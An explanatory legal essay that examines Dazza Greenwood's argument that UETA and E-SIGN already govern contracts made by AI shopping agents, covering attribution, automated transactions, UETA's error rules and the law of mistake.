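# Dazza Greenwood on Electronic Transactions Law and AI Agents

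## Greenwood's claim and the two statutes behind it

Daniel "Dazza" Greenwood is an American lawyer and technologist who argues that the United States already has most of the law it needs for AI agents that buy, book and negotiate for people. An AI agent here means software built on a large language model that takes actions for a user, such as finding a flight and paying for it. Greenwood points to two statutes from the early years of online commerce: the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 (UETA), a model text that 49 states have enacted, and the federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 (E-SIGN). Both give electronic contracts and signatures the same standing as paper ones, and both allow for contracts that software makes with no person watching.

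Greenwood called UETA "the forgotten framework" in Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents*, a post for the American consumer organization's innovation team. He wanted lawyers and developers to "leverage and extend" existing law instead of inventing new law. The same idea drives a project he leads at CodeX, Stanford Law School's center for legal informatics. The project page, Stanford Law School's *Agentic GenAI Transaction Systems*, lists three hypotheses:

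1. Key provisions of existing law, including UETA and E-SIGN, "can easily be leveraged" to deal with many of the crucial problems that AI agents raise.
2. Research should concentrate on AI systems that conduct a transaction between a user and a third party. That covers many present and near-term uses, and it unlocks the "forgotten value" of the old statutes.
3. A standard interface protocol for agents, informed by the principles of those statutes, would be a simple way to tie each action to a legally responsible party.

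Anyone can check the claim about existing law against the statutes, and the word in it most open to doubt is "easily". Greenwood is more careful in a paper he wrote with Diana Stern, a lawyer at the technology company Protocol Labs. *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (Stern and Greenwood, 2025) calls the implications of UETA's rules on errors for AI agents "complex and largely untested". The protocol can't be confirmed by reading UETA, because it depends on what companies build and agree to use.

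The hypotheses are Greenwood's own, not a Stanford position. According to a notice on the project page, CodeX lists its fellows' projects for information only, and neither CodeX, the law school, nor the university endorses them.

"Forgotten" may also have fit better when he wrote it than it does now. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, from the law firm Proskauer, starts from the same two statutes, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* treats UETA as plainly applicable to AI shopping agents, including when they make mistakes.

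The word "agent" has a much older meaning in law. A legal agent is a person or company that agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. What the agent does within its authority binds the principal, and the agent owes the principal loyalty. Software cannot be a legal agent because it is not a legal person, but the company that offers it to users might be one, as Stern and Greenwood point out in the first part of their series.

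### What UETA was for

Commercial law in the United States is mostly state law, so a company that sells nationwide may face fifty versions of one rule. A common remedy is the uniform act, a model law that the Uniform Law Commission drafts and promotes. The states appoint the commission's more than 350 members, who are lawyers, judges, law professors and legislators. A uniform act has no force until a legislature enacts it, and the legislature can change it first. The drafters also publish official comments on each section, which courts use as a guide, though the comments are not law.

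The problem that led to UETA was older than the web. American companies had been sending each other orders by computer since the 1980s, and their lawyers worried about whether the resulting contracts were enforceable. Firms that traded regularly could sign a paper agreement to cover their electronic messages, but it was unclear whether this solved the problem. Strangers who met online did not have that option because, as Wittie and Winn (2000) explain in *Electronic Records and Signatures under the Federal E-Sign Legislation and the UETA*, the cost of signing something on paper first would have been prohibitive.

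The obstacle was the many laws that assumed paper and ink. Under a statute of frauds, for example, a court will not enforce certain contracts without a signed writing. Other laws required people to keep paper records. Canceled checks are an example given in the prefatory note to the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which the Commission drafted under its earlier name, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. A study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had found more than 2,500 state laws that required people to keep the checks they wrote after the bank had paid them. If customers must keep the paper, the bank has to return it and cannot process the check purely as data.

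UETA covers all such laws with one rule of equivalence. Nobody may deny a record or signature legal effect solely because it is electronic, and where a law requires a writing or a signature, an electronic one is enough. The check-retention laws can remain in force because an electronic record now satisfies them.

The drafters described their approach as "minimalist and procedural" and stressed that UETA is not a general contracting statute. They left existing law to decide what it means to sign something and whose act a record was, and they deferred to the general law of mistake. The act applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances. UETA also has some rules of its own. The one that matters most to Greenwood is that a program's actions bind the person who uses it, whether or not a human reviewed the particular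 transaction.

The drafters' restraint both supports and limits Greenwood's claim. Because they wrote UETA in general terms and tied it to no particular technology, it can apply to software that nobody had built in 1999. But it leaves most of contract law unchanged, so it cannot supply a complete law of AI agents. Much of what Greenwood calls the existing framework is ordinary contract and agency law, which UETA mostly leaves courts to apply.

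### Why there is also a federal act

The commissioners started work on UETA in 1997 and approved the final text in July 1999. By June 2000, according to Wittie and Winn, eighteen states had enacted it and eleven more were considering it. That was fast for a uniform act but too slow for the technology and financial industries, which also disliked the changes some states were making to the text. Consumer advocates in California, the first state to enact UETA, had persuaded the legislature to exempt many state laws from it. Industry groups asked Congress for a federal version. E-SIGN became law on June 30, 2000, and most of it took effect that October.

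E-SIGN applies the same core rule of equivalence to transactions in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, and takes most of its definitions from UETA. Congress added detailed requirements for consumers' consent to electronic records and left out some of UETA's provisions, including those on attribution (whose act a record or signature was) and on mistakes in electronic contracting. The second omission is awkward for Greenwood because much of his practical advice to companies relies on UETA's rules on mistakes.

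Federal law normally overrides conflicting state law, but E-SIGN has an unusual exception that lets a state "modify, limit or supersede" its main provisions in either of two ways. The state can enact UETA in the form the commissioners approved in 1999, or it can pass a different law with alternative procedures for electronic records and signatures, as long as these are consistent with E-SIGN and do not favor a particular technology. So in a state that has enacted the official text, UETA generally replaces E-SIGN's core rules. Where a legislature has rewritten parts of UETA, federal law may override some of the changes, and Wittie and Winn expected it to be difficult to work out which ones.

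Greenwood and Stern count 49 states that have adopted UETA, while Greenwood's Consumer Reports post counts 52 states and territories. Both figures are right, because the larger one adds the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. Illinois became the forty-ninth state on June 25, 2021, according to DLA Piper's *With Illinois's adoption of UETA, United States near full adoption* (2021). UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, dates Puerto Rico's enactment to 2006 and the US Virgin Islands' to 2001.

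He also calls UETA "the law of the land", which is a slight overstatement. It consists of 52 separate enactments that are not identical. DLA Piper identifies California's long list of exemptions as the most notable departure. New York is the only state that has not enacted UETA, and its law governs many commercial contracts. It has its own Electronic Signatures and Records Act, which courts there have read as consistent with E-SIGN. A New Yorker whose AI agent orders the wrong thing can therefore rely on the federal rule of equivalence, but not on UETA's rules on error.

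### Greenwood before Congress in 1999

Greenwood knew both statutes when they were still drafts. On June 9, 1999, a few weeks before the commissioners approved UETA, he testified to a House subcommittee on the bill that became E-SIGN. He was then deputy general counsel of Massachusetts's Information Technology Division and spoke for the state, so the positions were his employer's as well as his own. In the hearing record, the House Committee on Commerce's *The Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (1999), the chairman counted 44 states with some kind of electronic signature law, no two of them the same. He thought it would take three to five years for all fifty states to adopt a uniform law, even on optimistic assumptions.

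Greenwood preferred the uniform law anyway. Requirements for signatures and writings appear in every part of state law, including some 4,515 sections in Massachusetts alone. He feared that a single federal rule would disturb areas unrelated to commerce, such as wills, powers of attorney and elections. The commissioners had spent years working through these connections, and he called the draft UETA "the single best, most comprehensive, well principled legislative effort to date". He accepted that industry could not wait for every legislature, so he proposed a narrow, temporary federal "bridge" that would return the field to the states once they had adopted a consistent law. E-SIGN's exception for states that enact UETA is close to this proposal, but New York has not enacted UETA, so the federal law still applies there.

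On technology, he cited Utah's digital signature law of the mid-1990s as a warning. The law was built around one technique, public key cryptography. It also offered state licenses to the companies that vouch for signers' identities, and limited those companies' liability. Greenwood told the committee that nearly every major company of this kind had declined to get a license in the three states that offered one. He also objected to milder versions, such as a rule that a valid signature must be under the signer's "sole control". The machine that signs an institution's checks would fail that test. Many password systems in everyday use would fail the companion requirement that a signature reveal any later change to the document. UETA's drafters removed such criteria from an early draft.

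Others at the hearing disagreed. Virginia's secretary of technology praised his state's law, which had these requirements. Ari Engelberg, the founder of Stamps.com, warned in his written statement that without a minimum standard, a company could pick a method weak enough for someone to forge a customer's acceptance. That worry has some force, because a neutral statute leaves the level of security to the parties, and in a consumer sale the merchant usually chooses it.

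Greenwood's answer to weak electronic signatures was to put the burden of proof on the party relying on them. He reasoned that this party can judge how much authentication the deal warrants and is most likely to hold the evidence. Some proposals would have presumed a signature genuine and required the supposed signer to show otherwise, which he thought was backwards.

Much of this carries over into his work on AI agents. He told Congress that the problems of electronic commerce might differ from those people predicted, and he is similarly reluctant to see new statutes for AI agents now. He recommended industry guidelines with model contract terms in 1999, and in 2025 he and Stern proposed a shared library of standard terms that AI agents could read. The argument about proof seems to carry over best. A merchant who takes an order from a program can insist on evidence of who authorized it,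 but a person who never authorized the order may have no evidence of that.

The continuity has limits. His prepared statement was about signatures and records, so it is evidence that he has long been familiar with these statutes, but not that he had an early view on software that makes contracts. He also told the committee that the internet was removing the need for middlemen, but his later work gives a central place to a new one, the company that provides the AI agent.

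### His writings on AI agents

Greenwood's main publications on the subject run from late 2024 to 2026, and several have co-authors:

- **October 18, 2024.** The "forgotten framework" post, by Greenwood alone, argues that UETA already covers AI agents. The date comes from the listing by Consumer Reports.
- **By January 2025.** The first CodeX post, with Stern, asks whether the provider of an AI agent is the user's legal agent. It is undated but came before the second.
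- **January 2025.** *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), with Tobin South, Alex Pentland and others, is about how a third party can verify whom an AI agent acts for.
- **January 21, 2025.** The second CodeX post, with Stern, deals with mistaken purchases.
- **March 2025.** Kesselman and Greenwood (2025), in *UETA Agent*, published demonstration code for handling errors in line with UETA.
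- **March 26, 2025.** The third CodeX post, by Greenwood and Stern, proposes legal safeguards that developers can build into the software.
- **May 2025.** Three more posts by Greenwood alone, which Consumer Reports dates to May 5, 19 and 30, take up loyalty, errors and dealings between one AI agent and another.
- **April 21, 2026.** Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, a report that Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative commissioned, tests whether an AI agent keeps to duties written into a contract. He starts from a question on which he finds existing law unsettled: whether AI agents owe fiduciary duties, the law's strictest duties of loyalty and care, to the people they serve.

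## How software can form a contract that binds its user

Greenwood and Stern call it "well-settled" under UETA that AI agents can form contracts for the people who use them. Greenwood gave an example in his Consumer Reports post: if an AI agent negotiates a cheaper subscription, the deal binds the user as though the user had done the negotiating. The argument runs like this:

1. An AI agent is an "electronic agent" in UETA's sense.
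2. Electronic agents can form contracts.
3. The law treats what an electronic agent does as the act of the person using it.
4. So the contract binds the user.

UETA's text supports the first two steps well. The third step depends heavily on law outside UETA, and so does the conclusion, because an action can be the user's without having the legal effect the other party wants.

### AI agents as "electronic agents"

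Section 2(6) of the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means used "independently" to start an action or respond to electronic records, "without review or action by an individual". The definition doesn't depend on how the program works, so it covers both a shop's order-taking website and a language model that searches for a flight and pays for it.

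Greenwood wrote that this definition "perfectly describes" AI agents built on language models. Proskauer's lawyers think such tools only "arguably" qualify, and the Future of Privacy Forum concludes that they can "probably" enter binding transactions.

Some AI agents ask the user to confirm each purchase. A person has then reviewed the order, and a court can treat the confirmation much like any other click on a "buy" button. The definition matters when the agent completes a purchase without asking. E-SIGN's version covers software that acts without a person's review "at the time of the action or response". UETA lacks those words, but its official comment describes a program that runs without further attention once someone has activated it. Software can therefore meet the definition even if the user wrote careful instructions beforehand.

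The more serious doubt comes from the same comment, in which the drafters assumed a program that could work only within "the technical strictures of its preset programming". They also thought that artificial intelligence might, during the life of the act, produce electronic agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they quoted a 1996 article by Allen and Widdison about computers that learn from experience and devise new instructions for themselves. They wrote that if such agents were developed, courts "may construe the definition of electronic agent accordingly". Greenwood and Stern list learning from past decisions among the abilities of the AI agents they discuss, so the drafters seem to have had roughly this kind of agent in mind.

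This is good evidence that the drafters did not mean to exclude AI, but it is only a suggestion in a comment. Section 6 supports Greenwood more strongly because it is part of the act itself. It requires courts to read UETA in a way that facilitates electronic transactions and is consistent with reasonable commercial practices as those expand. A reading that covered simple programs but excluded capable ones would be hard to reconcile with those instructions.

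Meeting the definition may not be enough to bind the user, though. The comment holds the user of an electronic agent responsible because a tool "has no independent volition of its own". Proskauer's lawyers point out that some AI tools may one day have a good deal of it. A court could then doubt this reason for holding the user responsible, even if it accepted that the AI agent met the definition. Software can't be the buyer because it isn't a legal person, but that doesn't prove that the user is the buyer.

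### Contracts that no person reviewed

UETA also defines an "automated transaction" as one in which, on at least one side, no individual reviews that side's acts or records "in the ordinary course". In the drafters' first example, a customer orders books from a website and the shop's computer takes and confirms the order. In their second, a carmaker's computer orders parts and the supplier's computer confirms the order because it falls within limits that each company has programmed.

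Ordinary online shopping has always been automated on the seller's side, and an AI agent automates the consumer's side too. The carmaker example shows that the drafters had thought about automated buyers, though not about household ones.

Section 14 then sets out three rules for automated transactions:

- Two electronic agents can form a contract between their users, even if no individual knew what the programs did or what terms resulted.
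- An electronic agent and an individual can form a contract. The individual might, for example, click a button knowing that the program will then complete the sale.
- The ordinary law that governs the contract determines its terms.

The first rule applies when an AI agent buys from an automated web shop, and the second applies when it buys a used bicycle from a person who answers messages. States have enacted this language with little change. For example, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* uses the drafters' wording for the rule on two electronic agents.

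According to the section's official comment, the intention needed to form a contract "flows from the programing and use of the machine", meaning that people supply it earlier, when they set the machine up and put it to work. This answers the old objection that a contract needs the assent of both parties, but a machine has no mind with which to assent and there may be no human paying attention at the moment of sale.

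Proskauer sees a problem with the phrase "programing and use", which appears to be based on the assumption that the programmer and the user have the same intention. That was a fair assumption about a carmaker running its own ordering system. But a company programs a consumer AI agent and someone else uses it, and they may want different things. Proskauer's example is a developer who designs a shopping tool to prefer a partner's store even when the store is poor value for the user. The firm's lawyers doubt that this alone would shift liability for a purchase from the user to the developer. They expect harder questions if the developer's and user's interests diverge further.

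Section 14 is also permissive, providing that a contract "may be formed" this way. This removes one reason for denying that the contract exists, but the merchant still has to show an offer, an acceptance and everything else contract law requires.

### Whose act the order was

Under section 9(a), an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. This is close to circular, since the section has no test for deciding whose act something was. The comment says a little more. A person's acts include those of human agents and also those of an electronic agent, "i.e., the tool, of the person". The drafters gave three examples of orders that belong to the person whose name is on them:

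- The person types the name in an emailed order.
- An employee types it, with authority to do so.
- The person's computer, programmed to reorder stock when inventory data comes in "within particular parameters", issues the order.

The third example is the closest thing in UETA to an AI shopping agent. It is an easy case because the computer does what its owner set it to do. None of the examples involves a program that goes beyond its limits or an employee who exceeds their authority.

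The drafters wanted to prevent anyone from attributing an order to a machine instead of to "the person operating or programing the machine". With a consumer AI agent, the operator and the programmer may again be different people. The prefatory note refers to binding "the user of the machine", which supports the merchant's usual answer, but it also leaves attribution to law outside the act. The two statements are consistent if the first means only that a user can't escape a contract because no human reviewed the order. The user can still argue that the order was not theirs.

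Section 9 of UETA mainly lets people prove attribution "in any manner", including by showing that a security procedure, such as a PIN or a digital signature, worked. Greenwood's post is therefore generous in crediting UETA with establishing how to determine on whose behalf an electronic agent is operating. A security procedure creates no presumption of attribution, but a strong one is more persuasive evidence than a weak one, and the drafters thought a merchant might need a strong one to answer a claim that a hacker had intervened. The National Consumer Law Center's *Challenging Electronic Assent* explains that when the existence of a contract is disputed, the party trying to enforce it has the burden of proof. Greenwood had asked Congress for a similar allocation of the burden in 1999.

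Even after a record is attributed to someone, its effect under section 9(b) depends on its context, any agreement between the parties, and other law.

UETA therefore leaves the hardest question to contract and agency law. Greenwood counts both as part of the existing framework, but how they apply here is uncertain. In October 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* noted that courts had not yet applied common-law agency principles to autonomous AI systems. "Well-settled" reasonably describes the rule that software can form contracts, but it is too strong for the claim that a particular AI agent's contract binds a particular user.

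### The condition in E-SIGN

Under federal law, section 7001(h) in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, nobody may deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Some summaries instead cite section 7001(e), which is about keeping accurate copies of records.

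If a New Yorker refuses to pay for something an AI agent ordered, the merchant can use this provision to defeat the argument that the contract is invalid because a program placed the order. But the merchant must first show, under some other law, that the program's action was legally the New Yorker's. E-SIGN has no rule for deciding that. It defines "electronic agent" but not attribution, and section 7001(b) doesn't change people's existing rights and duties, except for requirements to use paper and ink. Wittie and Winn thought that this gap, like the missing rule on errors, gave the remaining states a good reason to enact UETA.

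New York's own statute neither mentions nor forbids electronic agents. Proskauer suggests that a court there might apply 7001(h) or look to UETA and its comments for guidance. Where UETA's section 14 applies instead, attribution differs little in practice, because section 9 also refers the court to other law.

### Two pairs of running shoes

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to buy running shoes for under $120. The agent buys a pair for $95 from an automated web shop. In a second case, the agent gets the same instruction but buys a pair for $180.

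| Question | $95 pair | $180 pair |
|---|---|---|
| Is the software an electronic agent? (section 2(6)) | Very probably | Very probably |
| Did both sides agree to deal electronically? (section 5) | Yes, judging by their conduct | Yes, judging by their conduct |
| Can a contract form if no person reviewed the order? (section 14) | Yes | Yes |
| Was the order the user's act? (section 9) | Yes; it resembles the reordering computer | Open to dispute; other law decides |
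| What are the terms? (section 14(3)) | Other law decides | Other law decides |
| Can the user undo the purchase? | Section 10 and the law of mistake | Section 10 and the law of mistake |

Attribution is the only row where the price changes the answer. For the $180 pair, the merchant would say that the user chose this tool, started it and gave it a means of payment. The comment to section 2 states a general rule that whoever uses a tool is responsible for its results. If a company's inventory computer malfunctions and orders too much, the supplier will normally still think that the company placed the order.

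The user would point to the drafters' examples, in which the employee has authority and the computer stays within its parameters. A $120 limit looks like a parameter, and the agent exceeded it. This argument treats the software less like a tool and more like an employee, for whom the scope of authority matters. It also raises the question of what counts as "programing", which Proskauer finds unanswered in the comments. The agent went outside its programming if the user's typed instruction counts, but perhaps not if only the developer's work does.

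The merchant seems to have the better argument under UETA, since the drafters deliberately called an electronic agent a tool. The answer could change if the merchant knew about the limit, for example because the agent had sent it along with the order. Section 9(b) makes such circumstances relevant to the order's effect. A court might also set aside the comparison with a tool and apply agency law, which has its own rules about what a merchant may reasonably assume.

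### Whether the merchant agreed to deal with an AI agent

*Delegating to Machines*, a presentation on the law of AI agents, raises the objection that the merchant may not have consented to transact with AI agents. The objection is based on section 5, which requires both parties to have agreed to deal electronically.

The act requires the parties to agree to use electronic means, not to deal with a particular kind of customer. In the Uniform Law Commission's comment, someone who orders from an online bookseller has shown a willingness to deal electronically in that transaction. A merchant that runs a web shop has shown the same willingness, and a user who sends an AI agent to shop online seems to have done so too. Fine print is weaker evidence of agreement, and the drafters doubted that a clause on page 3 of a standard form would count if the buyer had never dealt with the seller electronically.

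The case is harder when a merchant bans AI agents in its terms or tries to block them. The merchant has still agreed to electronic dealing in general, so UETA probably applies. Whether it has agreed to this sale is a matter of contract law. If its system accepts the order, takes the money and ships the shoes, the merchant will have trouble denying that there was a sale. The user would have even more trouble using the merchant's ban to get out of it.

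### Purchases nobody foresaw

Greenwood and Stern are less confident in the second part of their series than in the first. They write that an AI agent "could easily overstep its intended authority" by filling gaps in its instructions, and they leave open whether the resulting agreements would bind the user.

Proskauer gives examples of how the tool might buy the wrong thing. In one, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium" dog food, and the tool orders 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. In another, a user asks for stock in a company that isn't publicly traded. The tool invents a ticker symbol that happens to belong to another company, and buys that company's stock.

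One reply is that section 14 has never required foresight, since the carmaker doesn't know in advance what its computer will order on a given day. This reply works for details, such as which $95 shoes the agent picks, but less well for the dog food. The carmaker fixed a rule that determined every order and could have predicted each one from the inventory figures, while a user can't predict a language model's orders that way.

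A court might still find that a contract formed and then consider whether the user can get out of it. That seems closer to UETA's design, which makes contracts easy to form and leaves most mistakes to other law. Under this approach, an AI agent could form a contract that the merchant can't enforce against the user.

### Terms nobody read

Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* distinguishes authorizing a purchase from assenting to its terms. A user may have authorized an agent to buy a replacement filter, but the resulting transaction doesn't necessarily amount to assent to every condition attached to the sale.

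Under section 14 of UETA, a contract can form even though no individual reviewed its terms, so a user can't avoid the contract simply by saying they never saw them. But the section leaves the content of the contract to other law. Proskauer likewise says that in ordinary online purchases, a click can serve as a signature if the usual requirements of notice and assent are met. The shoe buyer might owe $95 and still argue that an arbitration clause never became part of the deal. *Delegating to Machines* lists accepting such clauses among the actions that perhaps should always require a human.

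Notices to the user raise a similar problem. Under section 15 of UETA, a message counts as received once it reaches, in readable form, a system that the recipient uses for messages of that kind, even if no individual knows about it. An AI agent's inbox could be such a system. Yet UETA also preserves consumer laws that require a business to display information conspicuously or get a separate signature. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* says it is unclear whether a retailer meets its disclosure duties by giving key terms to the software instead of the person. It predicts that courts will extend UETA and E-SIGN to AI agents, but warns retailers not to assume that every purchase made by an agent will be enforceable against the consumer.

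### Courts and law reform

Searches up to early December 2026 found no US decision that applies UETA or E-SIGN to an AI agent built on a language model. The closest case is *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*. Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon. Amazon tried to block it, sent a cease-and-desist letter and then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. A trial judge issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, which the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit vacated on August 4, 2026.

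The decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the browser runs on the user's machine. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site but never communicate directly with Amazon's servers. The court held that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. It added that the statute is about access by a person, not a tool, "however advanced it is".

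This resembles the reasoning in UETA's comments, which treat the program as a tool and attribute its acts to a person. But it would be a mistake to rely heavily on the ruling in a contract case. The court was interpreting a statute that also carries criminal penalties, so it resolved doubts against liability, and it said that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The ruling also depended on the facts, and the answer might be different for an AI agent that contacts the shop from its provider's servers. Nor may the ruling be final. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the panel sent the case back to the trial court, and FindLaw reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on August 18 to rehear the appeal.

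Arbitrators are preparing for disputes over contracts made by AI agents. In *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, the American Arbitration Association introduces a paper by its president, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman. They consider what should happen when nobody can explain what an AI agent agreed to, or on whose authority.

There also appears to be no Uniform Law Commission project on AI agents or on revising UETA. The only committee in the commission's *Study Committees* list with AI in its name concerns state governments' use of AI. The seven committees announced in *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) deal with subjects such as deed fraud, pets in divorce and fraudulent checks, and none of the acts scheduled for the commission's *Annual Meeting 2026* concerned electronic contracts. The commissioners may not have decided that UETA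 is adequate, but for now, whether to adapt the 1999 definition is up to the courts.

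## Who can undo an AI agent's mistaken purchase

Greenwood and Stern begin the second part of their series with a shopping bot that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They tell companies that offer such bots to take section 10 of UETA seriously, because it can let the user reverse the purchase. Section 10 does let people undo some electronic mistakes, but it probably does not cover this one, because the drafters wrote the relevant rule for mistakes that people make, and the bot made this one.

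### What section 10 provides

The section applies when a "change or error" occurs in an electronic record during a transmission between the parties to a transaction. It has four paragraphs in the text of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. In the act, to "avoid" a record means to undo its legal effect.

1. If the parties agreed to use a security procedure to detect changes or errors, and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the faulty record. The procedure must be one that would have caught the problem.
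2. An individual who makes an error in dealing with another person's electronic agent can avoid the resulting record if the electronic agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
3. In all other cases, the effect depends on the parties' contract and on other law, including the law of mistake.
4. The parties cannot contract out of paragraphs (2) and (3).

Paragraph (2) sets three conditions. On learning of the error, the individual must promptly notify the other person and say that they did not intend to be bound. They must take reasonable steps to return what they received, or destroy it if the other person asks. They also must not have used it or received any benefit or value from it. The drafters gave the example of a buyer who returns information but has already had access to its contents. They also ruled out avoidance where the purchase changes in value before the buyer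 can return it. That would probably exclude Proskauer's example of the AI tool that buys stock in the wrong company.

According to the official comments, paragraph (2) is meant to encourage companies that sell through machines to build in safeguards. A person who mistypes an order to another person can often correct it in time, but a machine may already have shipped the goods. The drafters suggested a confirmation screen that shows the customer the whole order. Once a company has one, paragraph (2) no longer applies and the customer has to rely on other law.

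States have mostly kept this wording. Paragraph (3) of the Massachusetts Legislature's *Change or error during transmission of electronic record* refers to "other law" without mentioning the law of mistake, but this probably makes no difference because "other law" includes the law of mistake.

### The broad reading and the text

Greenwood and Stern write that section 10(2) lets customers reverse a transaction if the AI agent "did not provide a means to prevent or correct the error", and that a provider can't remove this right with a disclaimer. They recommend letting customers review and correct purchases before they become final. A customer who had that chance and didn't use it has arguably ratified the purchase, or adopted it as their own.

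This is sensible advice, but the wording of paragraph (2) gives it little support. The error has to be one "made by the individual", and the electronic agent has to be someone else's. Ordinarily, the individual is a shopper and the electronic agent is the shop's website. Greenwood and Stern instead treat the shopper's own AI agent as the electronic agent. In the official comment, the drafters limited the paragraph to "human error". They called an error that results from the electronic agent a "system error" and said it falls under paragraph (1) or, if that doesn't apply, under paragraph (3) and the law of mistake.

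The Future of Privacy Forum also reads the section broadly. It says individuals may avoid an AI agent's purchase if they had no chance to correct an error, "even if the user made the error". This is nearly the reverse of the text, because paragraph (2) covers only the user's own errors.

Greenwood has also co-written a narrower version of this claim that is much closer to the statute. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, from the same month as the post with Stern, he and his co-authors write that UETA contemplates relief "if an individual errs while interacting with an electronic agent" that has no reasonable correction mechanism. Proskauer is more cautious still, saying only that section 10 "may be relevant" when an AI tool misreads a prompt or hallucinates.

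Section 10 arguably applies when an AI agent misunderstands its user, even if it then sends the merchant exactly the order it had prepared. One could also object that the section covers only errors in transmission, and that none occurred here. But in one of the drafters' examples, a buyer orders 100 widgets and the buyer's own information processing system changes the order to 1,000 before it reaches the seller. The drafters counted this as a "change" within section 10. An AI agent that turns an order for one mug into an order for 100 seems similar to that system. By that comparison, the mug order falls within the section but not within paragraph (2), which requires a person's error.

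The best case for the broad reading starts from the drafters' view of an electronic agent as its user's tool. If the agent's order counts as the user's act, then the agent's mistake should arguably count as the user's mistake when the user tries to undo the purchase. Otherwise, the software would be treated as part of the user only when this helps the merchant. The comment about system errors may not rule out this reading, because the surrounding sentences are about the *other* party's electronic agent. The comments also aren't law, and the purpose of paragraph (2) is to encourage safeguards in automated selling.

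This is a respectable argument, but it leads to a slightly different conclusion from the one Greenwood and Stern want. If the AI agent is the user's tool, the electronic agent that has to offer a chance to correct the error is the merchant's website. If the website displayed an order summary and the AI agent clicked through it, a court would have to decide whether the user had been given that chance.

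The user could argue instead that the AI agent belongs to its provider, which is "another person". The provider's failure to ask for confirmation would then matter, as Greenwood and Stern assume. But the rest of paragraph (2) is written for a sale between two parties, where the person whose electronic agent took the order also receives the notice and the returned goods. The provider never sold the mugs, and the merchant may have had no control over the provider's design.

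### One hundred mugs, four ways

Suppose that each mug costs $20, so that the user meant to spend $20 and the order comes to $2,000.

If the user types "100" by mistake on the merchant's automated site, paragraph (2) applies as the drafters intended. If the site has no confirmation screen and no way to correct the order, the user can undo the purchase by acting promptly and returning the mugs. Returning all 100 and ordering again is safest, since using even one could count as a benefit. If the site did show "100 mugs, $2,000" and the user clicked "confirm", the user can't undo the purchase under paragraph (2).

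Greenwood and Stern describe a case in which the user correctly asks an AI agent for one mug and the agent orders 100. This case is the hardest to fit into their reading because the user made no error. Unless the merchant and the user had agreed on a security procedure, the law of mistake decides the outcome, and no contract term can exclude it. The user could rely on paragraph (2) only by arguing that a tool's mistake is its owner's mistake.

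The broad reading is more plausible if the user accidentally types "100" to the AI agent and the agent passes the order on unchanged, because the error is then a human one. The user can argue that the agent merely relayed the order to the merchant's website, much as a web browser would have done, so the user erred "in dealing with" the website. This seems a fair reading of the words. But it would give careless users a statutory right that careful users lack when their software makes the mistake. That odd result may be a reason for courts to read the paragraph more generously, or for legislatures to amend it.

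In the last version, the user and the merchant have agreed on a $50 limit for the AI agent's orders, but the merchant's system doesn't apply it. In the Consumer Reports post this example comes from, Greenwood treats such a limit as a security procedure, so a merchant who fails to apply it must let the consumer reverse the purchase. Paragraph (1) suits AI agents better than paragraph (2) because, according to the official comment, it covers machine errors as well as human ones.

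UETA defines a security procedure as a procedure for verifying that a record is a particular person's or "for detecting changes or errors in the information in an electronic record". The definition includes callbacks and other acknowledgment procedures. A $50 spending limit alone doesn't meet it, because the limit only restricts what the agent may buy. If the parties also agree that the merchant's system will hold any order above $50 until the user confirms it, that arrangement is very like a callback. Greenwood's example probably qualifies because it also includes an alert and a step in which the retailer verifies the amount with the consumer.

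The user still has to satisfy the rest of paragraph (1):

- The merchant must have agreed to the procedure. A limit that the user sets in the AI agent's app isn't enough.
- The user must have followed their own side of it.
- The procedure must have been able to catch this error. A $50 check would have stopped an order for 100 mugs but not an order for two, at $40.

Greenwood writes that the consumer could "recoup the excess funds", but the statute lets the consumer avoid the effect of the erroneous record, which suggests undoing the whole order rather than reducing it to $50. Paragraph (1) doesn't contain the conditions about returning goods, but the drafters noted that undoing a mistaken transaction normally requires restitution, so the consumer would probably have to send the mugs back. Merchants can also exclude paragraph (1) by contract, because paragraph (4) protects only paragraphs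 (2) and (3) from being changed by agreement.

### The wrong Paris and the law of mistake

Many errors by AI agents will therefore end up under the ordinary law of mistake. Greenwood and Stern use section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law by the American Law Institute. A person who was mistaken when they made a contract can avoid it if all of these are true:

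- The mistake concerned a basic assumption on which they made the contract.
- It had a material effect on the exchange, to their disadvantage.
- They do not bear the risk of the mistake.
- Enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, or the other party knew or had reason to know of the mistake.

The Restatement also covers mistakes caused by the other party's fault, which Greenwood and Stern's summary leaves out. This could matter if a confusing website misled the AI agent.

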